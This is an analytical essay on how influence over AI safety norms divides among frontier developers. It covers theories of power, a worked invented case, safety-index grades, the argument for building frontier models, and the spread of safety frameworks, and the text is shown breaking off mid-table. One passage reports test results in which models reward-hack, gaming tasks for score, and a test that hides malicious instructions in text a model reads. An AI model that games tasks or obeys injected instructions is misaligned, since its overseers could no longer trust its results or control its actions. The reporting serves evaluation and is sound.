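# Who sets the agenda for AI safety: how influence over industry norms is divided among developers

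## What it means to set the agenda for AI safety

Setting the agenda for AI safety means deciding which risks from artificial intelligence, and which remedies for them, people discuss before anyone decides what to do about them. Governments, universities and campaigners all help set it. So do the companies that build the most capable AI systems, because the way they test, report on and hold back products shapes what counts as responsible practice for everyone else. Finding out whether that influence lies with the largest companies, the most safety-minded ones or neither requires evidence of which companies influenced others, and such evidence is easy to misread. For example, two companies may have the same rule because one followed the other or because both received the same legal advice.

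### The companies and their vocabulary

A frontier developer is a company that trains AI models that are among the most capable available at the time. OpenAI makes the GPT models behind the chatbot ChatGPT. Anthropic, which former OpenAI employees founded, makes Claude, and Google DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, makes Gemini. Meta, which owns Facebook, became known in the field for its Llama models. xAI, which Elon Musk started, makes Grok. The leading Chinese developers include Alibaba, an online-retail group that makes the Qwen models, and DeepSeek, whose models share its name. Microsoft and Amazon also train models, but much of their influence comes from the data centres they rent to other developers. Nvidia designs most of the chips in those data centres.

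"AI safety" has no agreed scope. Navaie (2026), in *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research*, uses the term for the whole effort to prevent and reduce harm over the life of an AI system, through technical controls, company procedures and governance standards. Alignment is the narrower technical problem of keeping a very capable system's objectives and behaviour acceptably compatible with human values, even when someone attacks the system or conditions change.

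Companies' writing on safety covers less than Navaie's definition. Chalkidis and Søgaard (2026), in *Brainrot*, searched technical documents that OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Meta, Alibaba, xAI and DeepSeek published between 2022 and 2025 for words linked to particular risks. Discrimination and hate speech appeared from the start. Violent, sexual or illegal content, false information and malicious use were also well covered, and cyberattacks and weapons of mass destruction received more attention in the last two years. The documents had little on deskilling (the loss of abilities that people stop exercising) or on addiction to chatbots. Academic research followed a similar pattern. Of about 18,000 papers at leading AI conferences in 2025, ten dealt with harms to thinking or mental health, and none with deskilling.

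A keyword search is a crude measure because it counts a risk as "considered" if a document discusses it at all, and does not distinguish a serious programme from a token paragraph. The search also left out environmental and economic harms and the loss of human control over AI. Still, it gives a fair picture of how an agenda looks from outside, as a list that includes some risks and omits others.

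A safety framework is a company's published policy on which dangerous capabilities it tests for and what it will do when it finds them. A capability threshold is a level of dangerous ability at which the framework requires stronger safeguards. For example, a company might write that once a model can guide a novice through making a known biological weapon, nobody outside the company may use it until its filters have passed an outside test. A public commitment is a safety promise that a company signs or announces but that no law enforces. A norm is a practice that firms in an industry expect of one another, whether or not a law requires it. A single company can therefore write a safety framework in a few weeks but can't establish a norm alone.

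### Three kinds of power

The ideas needed to study agenda-setting come largely from a debate about city government. In *Who Governs?* (1961), the political scientist Robert Dahl tried to find out who ran New Haven, Connecticut, by following decisions on urban redevelopment, public schools and party nominations. He roughly measured a person's influence by how often they got an important policy through against opposition, vetoed someone else's policy, or started a policy that nobody opposed. Dahl was measuring the first kind of power, which is winning decisions. A company exercises it when its wording, rather than a competitor's, ends up in the final text of a joint pledge.

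In *Two Faces of Power*, Bachrach and Baratz (1962) replied that Dahl had looked for power only where decisions were made. They argued that a person or group also exercises power by sustaining values and procedural rules that keep certain issues out of public view. When this fully succeeds, there is no decision for a researcher to study. In one of Dahl's own cases, a citizens' commission in New Haven had never blocked a proposal by the mayor, Richard Lee, and Dahl took this as evidence that the commission was virtually powerless. Bachrach and Baratz answered that the commission might just as plausibly have been so powerful that Lee proposed nothing it would oppose.

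A year later, in *Decisions and Nondecisions*, Bachrach and Baratz (1963) named this practice "nondecision-making" and defined it as limiting actual decisions to "safe" issues by manipulating a community's dominant values, myths, institutions and procedures. Here, a veto means the power to stop a proposal, or keep it from being considered, without offering an alternative. Dahl's test detects vetoes cast openly but misses those that quietly keep a proposal from being considered.

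A topic can be missing from the agenda for several reasons. Chalkidis and Søgaard suggest five for why deskilling and addiction get so little attention: regulation pushes companies towards other risks; so do their commercial interests; the harms are hard to detect; other problems offer quicker progress; and academic research has followed the industry. They acknowledge that this list rests heavily on their own perception. Only some of these reasons involve one party's power over another. A missing topic is therefore a reason to investigate whether someone kept it off the agenda, but showing that they did takes further evidence.

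Steven Lukes added a third kind of power in *Power: A Radical View* (1974). Social Theory Applied's *Social theory and the problem of power pt 4 the 3rd dimension* (2013) quotes his central question, whether it is not "the supreme exercise of power to get others to have the desires" one wants them to have. In the first two kinds, the parties' interests conflict, but Anderson explains in *Dimensions of power* that in the third, the powerful avoid the conflict by shaping what others want. For example, a young researcher who has learned that weapons are a safety problem and that dependence on chatbots is a matter for someone else has no objection for anyone to suppress.

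Power that shapes what people want is the hardest kind to prove, because people under its influence look the same from outside as people who agree freely. It can also be unintentional. Bachrach and Baratz had already noted that those who dominate may not know it, because nobody has seriously challenged their position.

Agenda-setting belongs mainly to the second and third kinds of power. Winning a decision usually settles a matter already under discussion, although a firm that raises a new risk and gets its remedy adopted has both set the agenda and won the decision.

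### Why companies grow alike

If one firm shaped what the others do, their practices should resemble its own, but organisations grow alike for many reasons. The sociologists Paul DiMaggio and Walter Powell set out the standard account in *The iron cage revisited* (1983, reprinted 2000). They name three processes: coercive (pressure from those on whom an organisation depends), mimetic (imitation) and normative (shared professional training).

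All three were at work in WNET, a public television station in New York that the two men studied. Harrison (2024) writes in *Unlocking the “Iron Cage” of Corporate Conformity* that the station depended on government money that the Reagan administration had cut, so it had reason not to upset its critics in Washington. Organisations also tend to copy competitors when the future is uncertain, and employees who move between companies carry their habits with them. WNET's consultants then recommended a more top-down structure in place of its many small, autonomous departments, and the station came to resemble other broadcasters. The consultants' role is relevant to AI safety because firms that take the same advice will resemble each other even if none of them has looked at the others.

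Forty years later, Powell (2023) reduced the argument to a set of conditions in *The Iron Cage Revisited*. Fierce competition alone can make organisations in the same niche similar, because only one kind survives. Where competition is weaker, similarity may come from common regulation, professions and their credentials, or the difficulty of knowing what counts as success.

That last condition fits AI safety well. Navaie accepts that no finite set of tests can establish that a general-purpose system is safe, because there is no practical limit to what users may ask of it or what it may do. Outside checks might help, but they are scarce. In a pilot sample of ten alignment papers, he found none that cited an independent check of its central claim. This is thin evidence, since one person read only ten papers, and a fuller study may revise the figure. Whatever the figure, a company that cannot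 demonstrate that its safeguards work can at least show that they resemble those of a respected competitor.

So we should expect imitation here, and it can spread a practice that has little to recommend it except the standing of the firm that adopted it first. Powell would now add other mechanisms to the original three, including "convening", which he describes as agenda-setting. A firm that brings the others together and sets the topic may influence all of them, even if none of them copies any of its policy.

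### How a norm starts and spreads

A practice that firms share is a norm only if they expect it of each other. In *International Norm Dynamics and Political Change*, Finnemore and Sikkink (1998) studied how states come to share standards of conduct, using women's suffrage and the laws of war as their main cases. They define norms by a shared sense of "ought" and look for evidence of it in how states justify their actions. For example, the United States explained why it felt compelled to keep using land mines in South Korea, and they argue that it would have had nothing to explain if there were no norm against mines. Similarly, an AI developer that skips a test and publishes its reasons has acknowledged that others expected the test.

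On this account, a norm begins with "norm entrepreneurs", people who persuade others that an accepted practice is wrong. Henry Dunant, a Genevan banker changed by the battle of Solferino in 1859, helped found what became the International Committee of the Red Cross and pressed armies to treat the wounded and their medics as neutral. Norm entrepreneurs need an organisation to work from, and its other purposes may influence the norm they promote. Once enough states adopt the norm, it reaches a tipping point and a cascade begins. More states then adopt it with little pressure at home, because others praise or censure them, because they want to belong, and because their leaders want to think well of themselves. In the final stage, the norm is so familiar that hardly anyone discusses it. The "race to the top", the idea that one firm's higher safety standard pushes its competitors to match it,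 would be such a cascade among companies.

Twenty states, about a third of those then existing, accepted women's suffrage between 1848 and 1930, and some forty-eight more followed in the next twenty years. Finnemore and Sikkink conclude that tipping rarely occurs before a third of states have adopted a norm. They also concede that nobody has a theory of why it occurs or a way to predict when it will.

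Which states adopt a norm also matters. Some are critical because the norm cannot achieve its purpose without them. France and Britain, for example, both produced land mines and decided in 1997 to support the ban. Others matter because of their moral stature, as South Africa did under Nelson Mandela. Powerful states do not always lead. New Zealand, Australia and Finland were the first to give women the vote, and Britain and the United States followed ten to twenty years later. The land-mine ban also spread even though the United States refused to join the treaty.

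Applied to AI, this rules out neither candidate. A very large developer may be critical because a safety norm that it ignores protects few people, and a smaller one may be influential because others think it sincere. The one-third rule probably doesn't apply, though. It comes from a system of many states, and a third of a dozen firms is four, too few for a statistical regularity to mean much. Companies also compete for the same customers, so one that follows a rule alone may lose sales.

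### What agenda-setting is easily confused with

A company can be the first to publish a policy without setting the agenda. All its competitors may already have been drafting similar policies, or nobody may adopt its idea.

Being copied is better evidence of influence, but only of influence over standards, which is narrower than setting the agenda. Suppose the industry already agrees that it must test models for the ability to carry out cyberattacks, and every developer then adopts one firm's method. That firm has set a standard, but someone else put cyberattacks on the agenda. A firm can also set the agenda even if its own proposal is rejected, when every alternative addresses the risk that the firm was first to name.

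Compliance with a norm is weaker evidence of power than it seems. Bachrach and Baratz imagine an armed sentry who orders a stranger to halt, and the stranger halts. If the stranger is himself a soldier who would obey any sentry on principle, the gun made no difference and the sentry exercised no power. In their account, power requires three conditions: the two sides want different things, one gives way, and it does so for fear of losing something it values more. Similarly, a developer that keeps a pledge to test its models may have been running the same tests for years before anyone drafted the pledge.

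Finally, agenda-setting is a result that lobbying may or may not achieve. Lobbyists may fail, or they may get what they asked for without having influenced anyone. Bachrach and Baratz give the example of a president who sends Congress only the bills it is likely to pass, so his record of success does not show that he has power over it. The same is true of a company that asks legislators for what they already meant to enact. Lobbying can put a matter on the agenda or keep it off, and when it bends policy towards the industry at the public's expense, the usual term is regulatory capture. To tell whether lobbying set the agenda, one has to look at what it changed, which a count of meetings does not show.

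### Five tests of influence

The tests below apply to every firm in the same way. A firm's description of its own influence is a claim that also needs checking.

1. *Did the firm act first?* Publication dates are the starting point, but a company may follow a rule for a year before it prints it, so earlier drafts and earlier practice count as well. A firm that came second cannot have led on that rule. A firm that came first may or may not have.

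2. *Did others copy its particular details?* Any careful developer might decide to test for dangerous capabilities. Two developers are much less likely to arrive separately at the same odd number, the same coined phrase or the same omission. The more arbitrary the detail, the better the evidence, and a follower that openly credits its source is better still.

3. *Would the others have acted anyway, because of a common cause?* DiMaggio and Powell's account supplies most of the suspects: a law or an important customer that presses on everyone, consultants with one model to sell, staff who trained in the same places. A public accident could do the same. Nobody can run history again without the supposed leader, but it is sometimes possible to find a firm that felt the common cause and had no contact with the leader's rule. If that firm did the same thing at the same time, the leader's claim is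 in trouble.

4. *Did they accept a cost?* A follower that delays a product or turns away a customer has acted against its immediate interest, and this is the nearest thing to visible proof that something moved it. Taking over a competitor's vocabulary is free. The leader's own costs are a separate matter. Navaie describes a first-mover disadvantage for those who adopt a stricter research norm alone, and a firm that bears such a disadvantage shows that it means what it says, which is not the same as showing that anyone followed. The test also has a weak spot in Lukes's third kind of power, since a follower that has come to want the rule may not count its price as a loss.

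5. *For vetoes: what did someone propose and then drop, and at whose objection?* Drafts, minutes and responses to consultations are the places to look. A proposal that disappeared is not enough, because its sponsor may have thought better of it; there has to be an objector, and a sign that the objection made the difference. The test cannot reach the proposal that nobody made because everyone knew the answer, which was the problem with the mayor of New Haven. There, a comparison between what outsiders raise and what the industry discusses can justify suspicion but hardly a verdict.

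Adding these results up into a score would be a mistake, because a strong common cause can cancel a good result on dates. Influence over one rule also doesn't imply influence over the next. Bachrach and Baratz distinguish the scope of power (which matters it covers), its weight (how deeply it affects people) and its domain (how many people it reaches). They point out that a traffic policeman's power over a citizen may be limited to the citizen's driving.

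### A worked case

Larch and Rowan are two invented developers. In March, Larch publishes a rule that it will test a model every 45 days during training for the ability to break into computer networks, and will stop training if the model scores above a fixed level. In September, Rowan publishes a rule with the same 45-day interval and the same name for the tests, "intrusion checkpoints". Larch's chief executive tells a newspaper that Rowan has followed Larch's lead.

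Larch came first by six months, and nothing suggests that Rowan had tested at fixed intervals before. The details also point to Larch as the source. A firm choosing its own interval would more naturally have picked a month or a quarter, and Larch coined the phrase "intrusion checkpoints". However, Rowan copied only the timetable and the name, and left out the promise to stop training.

A common cause probably explains why both Larch and Rowan test regularly. In June, a government institute urged all developers to test their models at regular intervals during training, without saying how often. A third company, which had paid no attention to Larch, began monthly tests in August. Rowan would therefore probably have started regular testing whatever Larch did, so Larch probably influenced only the interval and the name. If one consultancy turned out to have recommended the same timetable and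 name to both firms, Larch would have had no influence on those either.

Rowan's training runs last about five months, and each round of tests holds up its engineers for two days, which is a modest but real burden. If its runs had lasted only a month, the rule would never have applied, and Rowan could have copied it without any delay.

The newspaper missed Rowan's influence on the rule, which shows up under the veto test. In January, Larch showed a working group of developers a draft that required every company to publish its scores. According to the minutes, Rowan objected that the scores would help attackers and said it would not join a rule with that clause. Larch offered to keep the clause but delay publication. Rowan refused, and the March version omitted the clause. Larch could still have published its own scores, but it chose not to do so alone.

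Larch's chief executive was right about the 45 days. But the institute got the industry to test at regular intervals, and Rowan, the supposed follower, kept publication of the scores out of the rule.

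## Large firms and safety-minded firms: how the two overlap

Which developers count as the largest or the most safety-minded depends on the measure, so one must choose measures before judging which group leads the rest. For example, OpenAI has more users than Anthropic but less revenue. Google DeepMind's models do very well in tests of one danger and badly in tests of another.

### Which firms are the largest

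Anthropic leads OpenAI on revenue. It took in about $17 billion in the third quarter of 2026 and OpenAI $10 billion, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI Q3 revenue soars nearly 50% to US$10 billion*, though the two companies have historically calculated revenue in different ways. Anthropic also leads on annualized revenue, which projects recent sales over a full year. NDTV Profit's *Anthropic Run-Rate Revenue Jumps $10B To $81B* puts Anthropic's at about $81 billion at the end of October, and Hindustan Times' *OpenAI Trails Internal Targets in Year-End Push to Increase Revenue* puts OpenAI's at about $50 billion at the end of November. Anthropic's lead is recent. Its sales for all of 2025 were $4.6 billion, according to CNA's *Anthropic points to AI dangers, soaring sales in IPO filing*.

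OpenAI and Google have far more users than Anthropic. ChatGPT has about 100 million paying customers, or 8.5% of its weekly users, according to PYMNTS's *OpenAI Revenue Hits $10 Billion As Losses Mount* (2026), which implies nearly 1.2 billion weekly users. Gemini has reached 1 billion users, according to El Cronista's *Anthropic Goes Public*. Anthropic earns much of its money from businesses, and about 11,900 customers each bring in at least $100,000 a year. These companies may therefore influence norms differently, since one with a billion users can change what the public expects of a chatbot, while one that supplies large businesses can change what their purchasing departments ask of other suppliers.

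Anthropic first sold shares to the public in November. At the top of its price range, El Cronista calculates, the company was worth close to $1 trillion, or $1.4 trillion including options and other potential shares. Investors had valued OpenAI at $1.25 trillion, so which company was worth more depended on how one counted Anthropic's shares. By early December, Anthropic's shares had risen 45% above their listing price, which probably put it ahead on either count.

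When a company has businesses besides AI, its valuation mostly shows how much it could spend on AI. SpaceX, which owns xAI, was worth about $1.75 trillion when it listed in June (Los Angeles Times, *Anthropic says its goal is to help humanity*, 2026), but that figure also covers its rockets and satellites. Meta, which has a large advertising business, was aiming in the autumn to raise up to $95 billion by selling new shares (Cyprus Mail, *AI safety concerns and mounting losses shadow Anthropic’s landmark IPO*, 2026).

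Computing power is harder to compare because companies disclose what they have agreed to buy more readily than what they are running. OpenAI has committed to around $750 billion of computing by the end of the decade. Anthropic's spending commitments are larger in total, at about $900.9 billion, but only about half of that falls before the end of 2030. Anthropic also rents much of its capacity from competitors. CNA lists commitments of up to $120.5 billion for SpaceX, about $110 billion for Amazon and an estimated $125 billion to $150 billion for Google. Anthropic would therefore probably rank much lower by data centres owned than by computing used.

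Model rankings change quickly. The Future of Life Institute chose companies for its *AI Safety Index* (2026) partly from the 11 April standings on Arena, a website where people vote on competing models' answers. DeepSeek had no model in the top ten then, but released a new one soon afterwards. Rankings also depend on what the models are used for. In *AI #197*, the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz judged OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra intelligent but in many ways less useful than its predecessor, and he kept working mostly with Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5.

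OpenAI and Anthropic can therefore each claim to be the larger company. Anthropic is now among the largest developers on every measure except consumer use, and that matters more to the question of who leads than which of the two is larger.

### Which firms are the most safety-minded

The AI Safety Index is the best-known comparison of developers' safety practices. The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that works to reduce large-scale risks from technology, publishes it about twice a year. For the July 2026 edition, the institute's staff collected public documents and press reports up to 3 June and sent a 35-question survey to the nine companies, five of which answered. They sorted the evidence under 37 indicators in six domains: risk assessment, current harms, safety frameworks, existential safety (plans for controlling AI that matches or exceeds human abilities), governance, and information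 sharing.

Seven outside experts then graded the companies in the domains closest to their own work, and each decided how much weight to give each indicator. The institute converted the letter grades to numbers, from 4 for an A to 0 for an F, averaged the experts' grades in each domain, and then averaged the six domains. Existential safety, which has four indicators, therefore counts as much as information sharing, which has ten.

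Anthropic came first with 2.66, a C+. OpenAI scored 2.28, just under the 2.3 needed for a C+, and Google DeepMind scored 2.01. Anthropic led five of the domains and OpenAI led risk assessment. Every company did poorly on existential safety, where the best grade was a D+.

Anthropic's lead over the next firm was larger in the first edition of the index. A forum post, *"Future of Life Institute" AI Company Safety Assessment Report 2024*, quotes a magazine report that gave Anthropic a C in 2024 and the other five companies a D+ or lower, including an F for Meta. Meta has since climbed to fourth place with a D+. Some of this improvement may be better disclosure, which is hard to distinguish from better practice using the index.

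The Future of Life Institute acknowledges that its AI Safety Index relies mainly on what companies publish. It cannot verify their claims and has to assume that official reports are true. It can't assess how well a company protects its models from theft, because companies rarely disclose this. It also concedes that the index may undervalue safety culture, because culture leaves few documents. eWeek's *No Major AI Lab Tops C+ in 2026 AI Safety Index* (2026) adds that the scores do not certify how safely any particular model performs in use.

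Some of the index's indicators reward agreement with a policy, and another rewards answering the institute's own survey. For example, a company gets credit for endorsing a 2025 call to prohibit superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it is safe, but a developer could run excellent tests and still think that call mistaken. Money probably helps too, since a rich company can pay outside testers and employ people to write safety documents, so the index may partly measure size. The index also has no indicator for whether other firms follow a company's example, so a developer could earn an A without influencing any of them.

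Tests of how models behave produce a different order. iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models* describes a tracker of 17 such tests that Gray Swan, an AI safety start-up, launched in December 2026. One measures reward hacking, in which a model exploits a loophole to score well without doing the task. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra did this in 0.8% of cases and Anthropic's two leading models in 4.1%, compared with 50.9% for xAI's Grok 4.7 and 62.8% for Google DeepMind's Gemini 3.8 Flash. Google's larger Gemini 4 models did best on another test, which hides malicious instructions in text that the model has to process. Attackers succeeded against them less than 3% of the time. A firm's rank therefore depends on which product is tested and for which danger, though the two Google results come from different models and don't show that a single model did well on one test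 and badly on the other.

A third measure is what a firm gives up. Anthropic refused to give the Pentagon unrestricted use of its models, because of concerns about autonomous weapons and domestic surveillance, and lost the contract. The Defense Department later barred it as a supplier, according to CNA. Yet Anthropic also weakened its promise to pause if it could not make a model safe, as did OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta. The index's reviewers also criticised Anthropic for "questionable military engagements", including a reported link to a strike on a school in Minab during the American campaign against Iran. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said he did not know how the military had used the company's system in one such strike.

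Events after June could raise or lower the grades. In October, Mowshowitz reported in *AI #190* that OpenAI had dismissed three safety researchers without a good explanation. By December, OpenAI had announced that it would allow some form of embedded evaluators, outside assessors with standing access to its internal safety work.

Anthropic ranks first in the index and near the top in Gray Swan's tests, and at least one of its refusals has visibly hurt it. This is enough to call it the most safety-minded of the large developers, if that means only that it does better than its competitors.

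### The developers on both measures

The table sets the index's scores beside the clearest available evidence of each developer's size.

| Developer | Size | Future of Life Institute score and grade, July 2026 | Grade, December 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Very large: about $81 billion in annualized revenue | 2.66, C+ | C+ |
| OpenAI | Very large: about $50 billion in annualized revenue, nearly 1.2 billion weekly users | 2.28, C | C+ |
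| Google DeepMind | Very large: 1 billion Gemini users | 2.01, C | C |
| Meta | Very large: aiming to raise up to $95 billion in new shares | 1.32, D+ | D |
| Z.ai (China) | Smaller | 0.88, D- | D |
| Alibaba Cloud (China) | Large: part of a major online-retail group | 0.87, D- | D- |
| xAI | Very large through its owner, SpaceX | 0.65, F | D |
| DeepSeek (China) | Smaller: no model in Arena's top ten in April | 0.47, F | D |
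| Mistral (France) | Smaller: Europe's leading developer | 0.33, F | Not graded |
| Safe Superintelligence | Small | Not graded | Not graded |

The index also leaves out Microsoft, Amazon and Nvidia.

The three firms with the best grades are also among the largest. A developer that copies one of them may be doing so because of that firm's reputation for safety or because of its size, and the copying looks the same either way. Nine graded companies are too few to separate the two explanations statistically. Size may also lead to good grades, because large firms can afford the work that earns them, and a reputation for safety may help a firm grow if business customers prefer suppliers they think are careful.

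Firms that are high on one measure and low on the other are therefore the most informative. xAI has SpaceX's money behind it and trains frontier models, but the index's reviewers found no evidence of a meaningful safety team. xAI has published a safety framework, but the reviewers found no procedure tying its capability thresholds to release decisions. If other developers adopted xAI's way of handling risk, its size or the quality of its models would be a much better explanation than its reputation for safety.

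Safe Superintelligence is the opposite case. Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, started it with two colleagues in 2024 to build a safe superintelligence and nothing else. If larger developers copied its methods, its size could not be the reason. However, it publishes little, so they have almost nothing to copy, and one cannot infer from a lack of imitators whether they would listen to a small firm that shared its work.

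Anthropic is the most useful case because it has grown from a small firm into a large one. When it published its first safety framework in 2023, it was two years old and had a small fraction of its 2026 revenue. If competitors began imitating the framework while Anthropic was still small, its size did not cause the imitation, but size becomes the better explanation if they took an interest only once Anthropic was winning their customers.

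The order of events is only partial evidence of who influenced whom. Anthropic already trained frontier models in 2023, so if other firms imitated it early on, that would show that a developer can lead without being among the largest, but not that it can lead without frontier models. Several firms could also have acted in the same year because of a common cause, such as pressure from governments.

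### The argument for building frontier models

In *Core Views on AI Safety* (2023), Anthropic gave mainly research reasons for building frontier models. It argued that some dangers may appear only in very capable systems and that some safety methods work only on large models, so researchers without such models might miss the most important problems. Anthropic accepted that this research could speed up the arrival of dangerous technology, but argued that keeping the most careful researchers far behind the frontier was also risky. It planned to commit publicly to not developing models beyond certain capabilities unless it could meet safety standards.

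That is a reason to have frontier models to study. The argument about influence goes further and has three premises: governments and competitors pay attention only to firms at the frontier; a safety-minded firm at the frontier will use its standing to raise the industry's norms; and this benefit outweighs the harm one more competitor does by speeding up the race. The conclusion is that a safety-minded firm should build frontier models. The "race to the top" is part of the second premise.

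Anthropic's later statements rest on a similar view of its own role. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic’s IPO filing warns of catastrophic AI risks to humanity* reports that the company's October 2026 share prospectus describes a "different approach from that of a typical company". CNA describes a dominant belief among Anthropic's researchers that AI needs "a safe pair of hands". Each step of the argument for this role needs separate support.

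Organisations can influence AI safety without building frontier models. METR, which tests AI systems, is influential but does not build them. Neither does the Future of Life Institute, yet OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta, Anthropic and Z.ai all answered its long survey. Building frontier models also does not by itself make a company an authority on safety, as xAI shows.

A weaker version of the claim is more plausible. An outsider can propose a rule, but only a firm with a competitive product can show that a company can follow the rule and stay competitive. If a developer delays a release for a month of extra tests and keeps its customers, other companies can less easily argue that such a delay would drive customers away. Safe Superintelligence cannot show this until it has customers. On this version, a safety-minded developer can provide evidence that METR cannot, though it is one source of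 influence among several.

Anthropic has used its standing to raise norms in some respects. Its highest grade in the index, a B+, was for information sharing, and Amodei wrote in December about steps the company had taken on its own towards the legislation he wants. But a firm whose example others follow can also lower norms. One reviewer for the index judged that Anthropic's retreat on its framework had "undermined safety frameworks across the board". That may overstate Anthropic's influence, because OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta were under the same competitive pressure and might have weakened their own pledges anyway.

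Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, interprets Anthropic's prospectus to mean that the company will bring in embedded evaluators on its own but will slow development only if the whole industry does. On this reading, competitors can copy Anthropic's less demanding measures, but it will not be the first to take the most demanding one, slowing development.

OpenAI is an earlier test of the same premise. *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* (Felstead, 2025) quotes its charter, which promised that OpenAI would stop competing with a safety-conscious project that came close to human-level AI first, and would help it instead. Few companies have made a stronger promise about racing. *OpenAI makes revenue its ‘north star’ ahead of its planned IPO* (Constantin, 2026) reports that a December 2026 memo by Greg Brockman, another of OpenAI's co-founders, made "time-discounted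 revenue" the company's guiding aim. OpenAI's second place in the index suggests that it has not abandoned safety, but the memo shows that a founding promise is weak evidence of what a firm will want once it has reached the frontier.

**The gain outweighs the added racing.** Felstead describes the race as a collective action problem. Developers would all be safer if they all took more time, but each has a reason to hurry because it fears the others will. Another strong competitor adds to that pressure. OpenAI spent much of 2026 trying to catch up with Anthropic in coding and office tools, partly through new models and steep price cuts. Anthropic's spending also helps its competitors. Once all the capacity under their agreements is available, Anthropic will pay about $3.1 billion a month to SpaceX, which owns the lowest-graded of the very large developers.

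Defenders can answer that the race would go on without Anthropic. OpenAI, Google, Meta and xAI would still compete with each other, and another company would rent the chips. If so, Anthropic speeds up the race only a little, and even a modest improvement in norms would justify its presence.

The good and harm done by such a firm could be closely balanced. Suppose, to use invented numbers, that the chance of a catastrophe is 10% without the firm, and that its good example cuts this by a tenth, to 9%. If the firm also speeds up the race, and this raises the remaining risk by more than a ninth, the total exceeds 10% and the firm has made matters worse. Nobody can measure either effect nearly that precisely, so the claim that the firm does more good than harm remains a judgement. A firm such as Safe Superintelligence, which set out to sell nothing on the way to its goal, would add less commercial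 pressure but also gain less of the influence that is supposed to compensate for it.

Cooperation might offer some of the gain with less racing. Felstead suggests that developers run joint tests, report accidents to one another, and agree to pause when a model crosses a set threshold. But developers worry that competition law forbids such arrangements, and Anthropic asked American regulators for guidance on this in 2024. Some of these arrangements would also be open only to firms with frontier models to test or pause. The legal uncertainty gives developers a reason to try to lead by example, because that needs no agreement.

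### The objection that only profit-maximisers stay at the frontier

The whole argument depends on a firm being able to reach the frontier, stay there and remain safety-minded, which some critics of the industry deny. They argue that frontier models cost so much that developers need large investors and suppliers of computing power, who expect a return. If a developer gave up large profits for safety, its backers could move their money and chips to a less scrupulous competitor. Any firm that stays at the frontier must therefore behave like a profit-maximiser, whatever its founders believe. On this view, its safety policies will last only until they become expensive, and its advice to governments is ordinary corporate lobbying.

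The weakened pause pledges fit this account, since a pause is the most expensive measure a safety framework can require. Brockman's memo fits it too. OpenAI plainly needs outside money, since it had an operating loss of $10.9 billion in the third quarter of 2026, according to PYMNTS. Anthropic lost only $567 million, but it must make many of its computing payments whether or not it uses the capacity. NDTV Profit reports that $70.7 billion of Anthropic's commitments fall due in the year after September 2026, an amount equal to nearly nine-tenths of its annualized revenue at the end of October. Long contracts can push a company to keep selling even without pressure from shareholders.

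Safety is often profitable, because businesses want reliable software and will pay for it. Anthropic's shareholders also have limited power. Its seven founders control the company, and people who bought shares in November have no say in running it, according to the Los Angeles Times. Mowshowitz estimates that Anthropic had $131 billion in cash before the share sale, enough to cover its commitments for almost two years at the coming year's rate, excluding wages and other costs. The company could probably afford a pause of some months, though it would be painful.

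However, founder control only replaces the investors' motives with the founders' own, and the founders may decide that their mission requires growth. Mowshowitz reads Anthropic's prospectus as making self-improving AI the core of the business plan and warning that the company will lose to its rivals without it. A company can reach that conclusion out of concern for safety and still act much as a profit-maximiser would.

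The Pentagon contract is the best evidence against the objection, because Anthropic gave up a powerful customer and made an enemy of the administration. But Anthropic's sales more than doubled from the first quarter of 2026 to the second, so the loss did not threaten its position as a frontier developer.

The other hard cases count against the word "only", but they do not make the argument for racing valid. Investors put billions of dollars into Safe Superintelligence before it had a product, so some investors will wait for a return, though outsiders cannot tell whether the company is near the frontier. A developer that does not depend on investors can put safety first, but it will not necessarily do so. SpaceX can support xAI from its other businesses, so xAI does not need quick profits, but it has still earned an F.

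## How published safety frameworks spread from one firm to twelve

Anthropic published the first safety framework in September 2023, and by March 2025 eleven other companies had published their own. Few safety practices have such a clear record of dates and texts, so this is the natural place to look for a race to the top. That record begins with earlier work outside Anthropic.

### An idea from outside the industry

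In 2023, METR, the model-testing organisation, and Holden Karnofsky, who later joined Anthropic, proposed that developers make conditional promises. If a model turned out to have a certain dangerous ability, the company would not train or release it without certain protections. They called a document setting out these promises a responsible scaling policy.

Karnofsky gives three goals for these policies. The first was to get companies to develop protections faster. A developer that had publicly called a protection necessary would be embarrassed to lack it when a dangerous model arrived, so its staff would work harder to have it ready. The second was to test practices that could later become regulation, since a government can more easily require what large companies already do. The third was for developers to come to agree on which risks matter and what reduces them.

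A long voluntary pause was not a goal, although many people at the time assumed it was. Under METR's original proposal, a company might in some circumstances keep building more capable models if it thought its competitors were creating unacceptable risks and it had tried everything else, including intensive lobbying for regulation. It would have to tell its employees, its board and the government that its own work was no longer safe.

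Anthropic adopted the idea first. Williams and Freund explain in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, written for the research organisation GovAI, that the company's Responsible Scaling Policy defined "AI Safety Levels" (ASLs), which matched each level of dangerous ability to the protections it required. In later versions, for example, a model that could significantly help someone with an undergraduate science degree to make a biological or nuclear weapon needed ASL-3 protections. These guarded against misuse by customers and theft of the model's weights, the numbers that make up a trained model.

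If Anthropic could not put those protections in place immediately, it could use temporary measures of equal strength. If it could not do that either, it would withdraw the model. It would also pause training any equally capable model until its security met the standard.

In Finnemore and Sikkink's terms, then, METR and Karnofsky were the norm entrepreneurs, and Anthropic was the first company they persuaded.

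### Three before Seoul, nine after

In May 2024, a group of companies pledged at a summit in Seoul to publish safety frameworks. Three of them, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, already had one, according to METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2024). METR's March 2025 edition covered all twelve frameworks, so the other nine companies published theirs within about ten months of the pledge.

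Magic, a start-up that builds coding models, was among the first of the nine, and an early METR edition mentioned its policy in a footnote. NVIDIA was the last, and the only one of the twelve missing from an older copy of METR's running list. Most of the table's dates for later versions come from the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Risk Treatment* (2025).

| Developer | Framework | First published | Later versions |
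|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Responsible Scaling Policy | September 2023 | 2.2, May 2025; 3.0, February 2026 |
| OpenAI | Preparedness Framework | Before the Seoul summit | 2, April 2025 |
| Google DeepMind | Frontier Safety Framework | Before the Seoul summit | 3.0, September 2025 |
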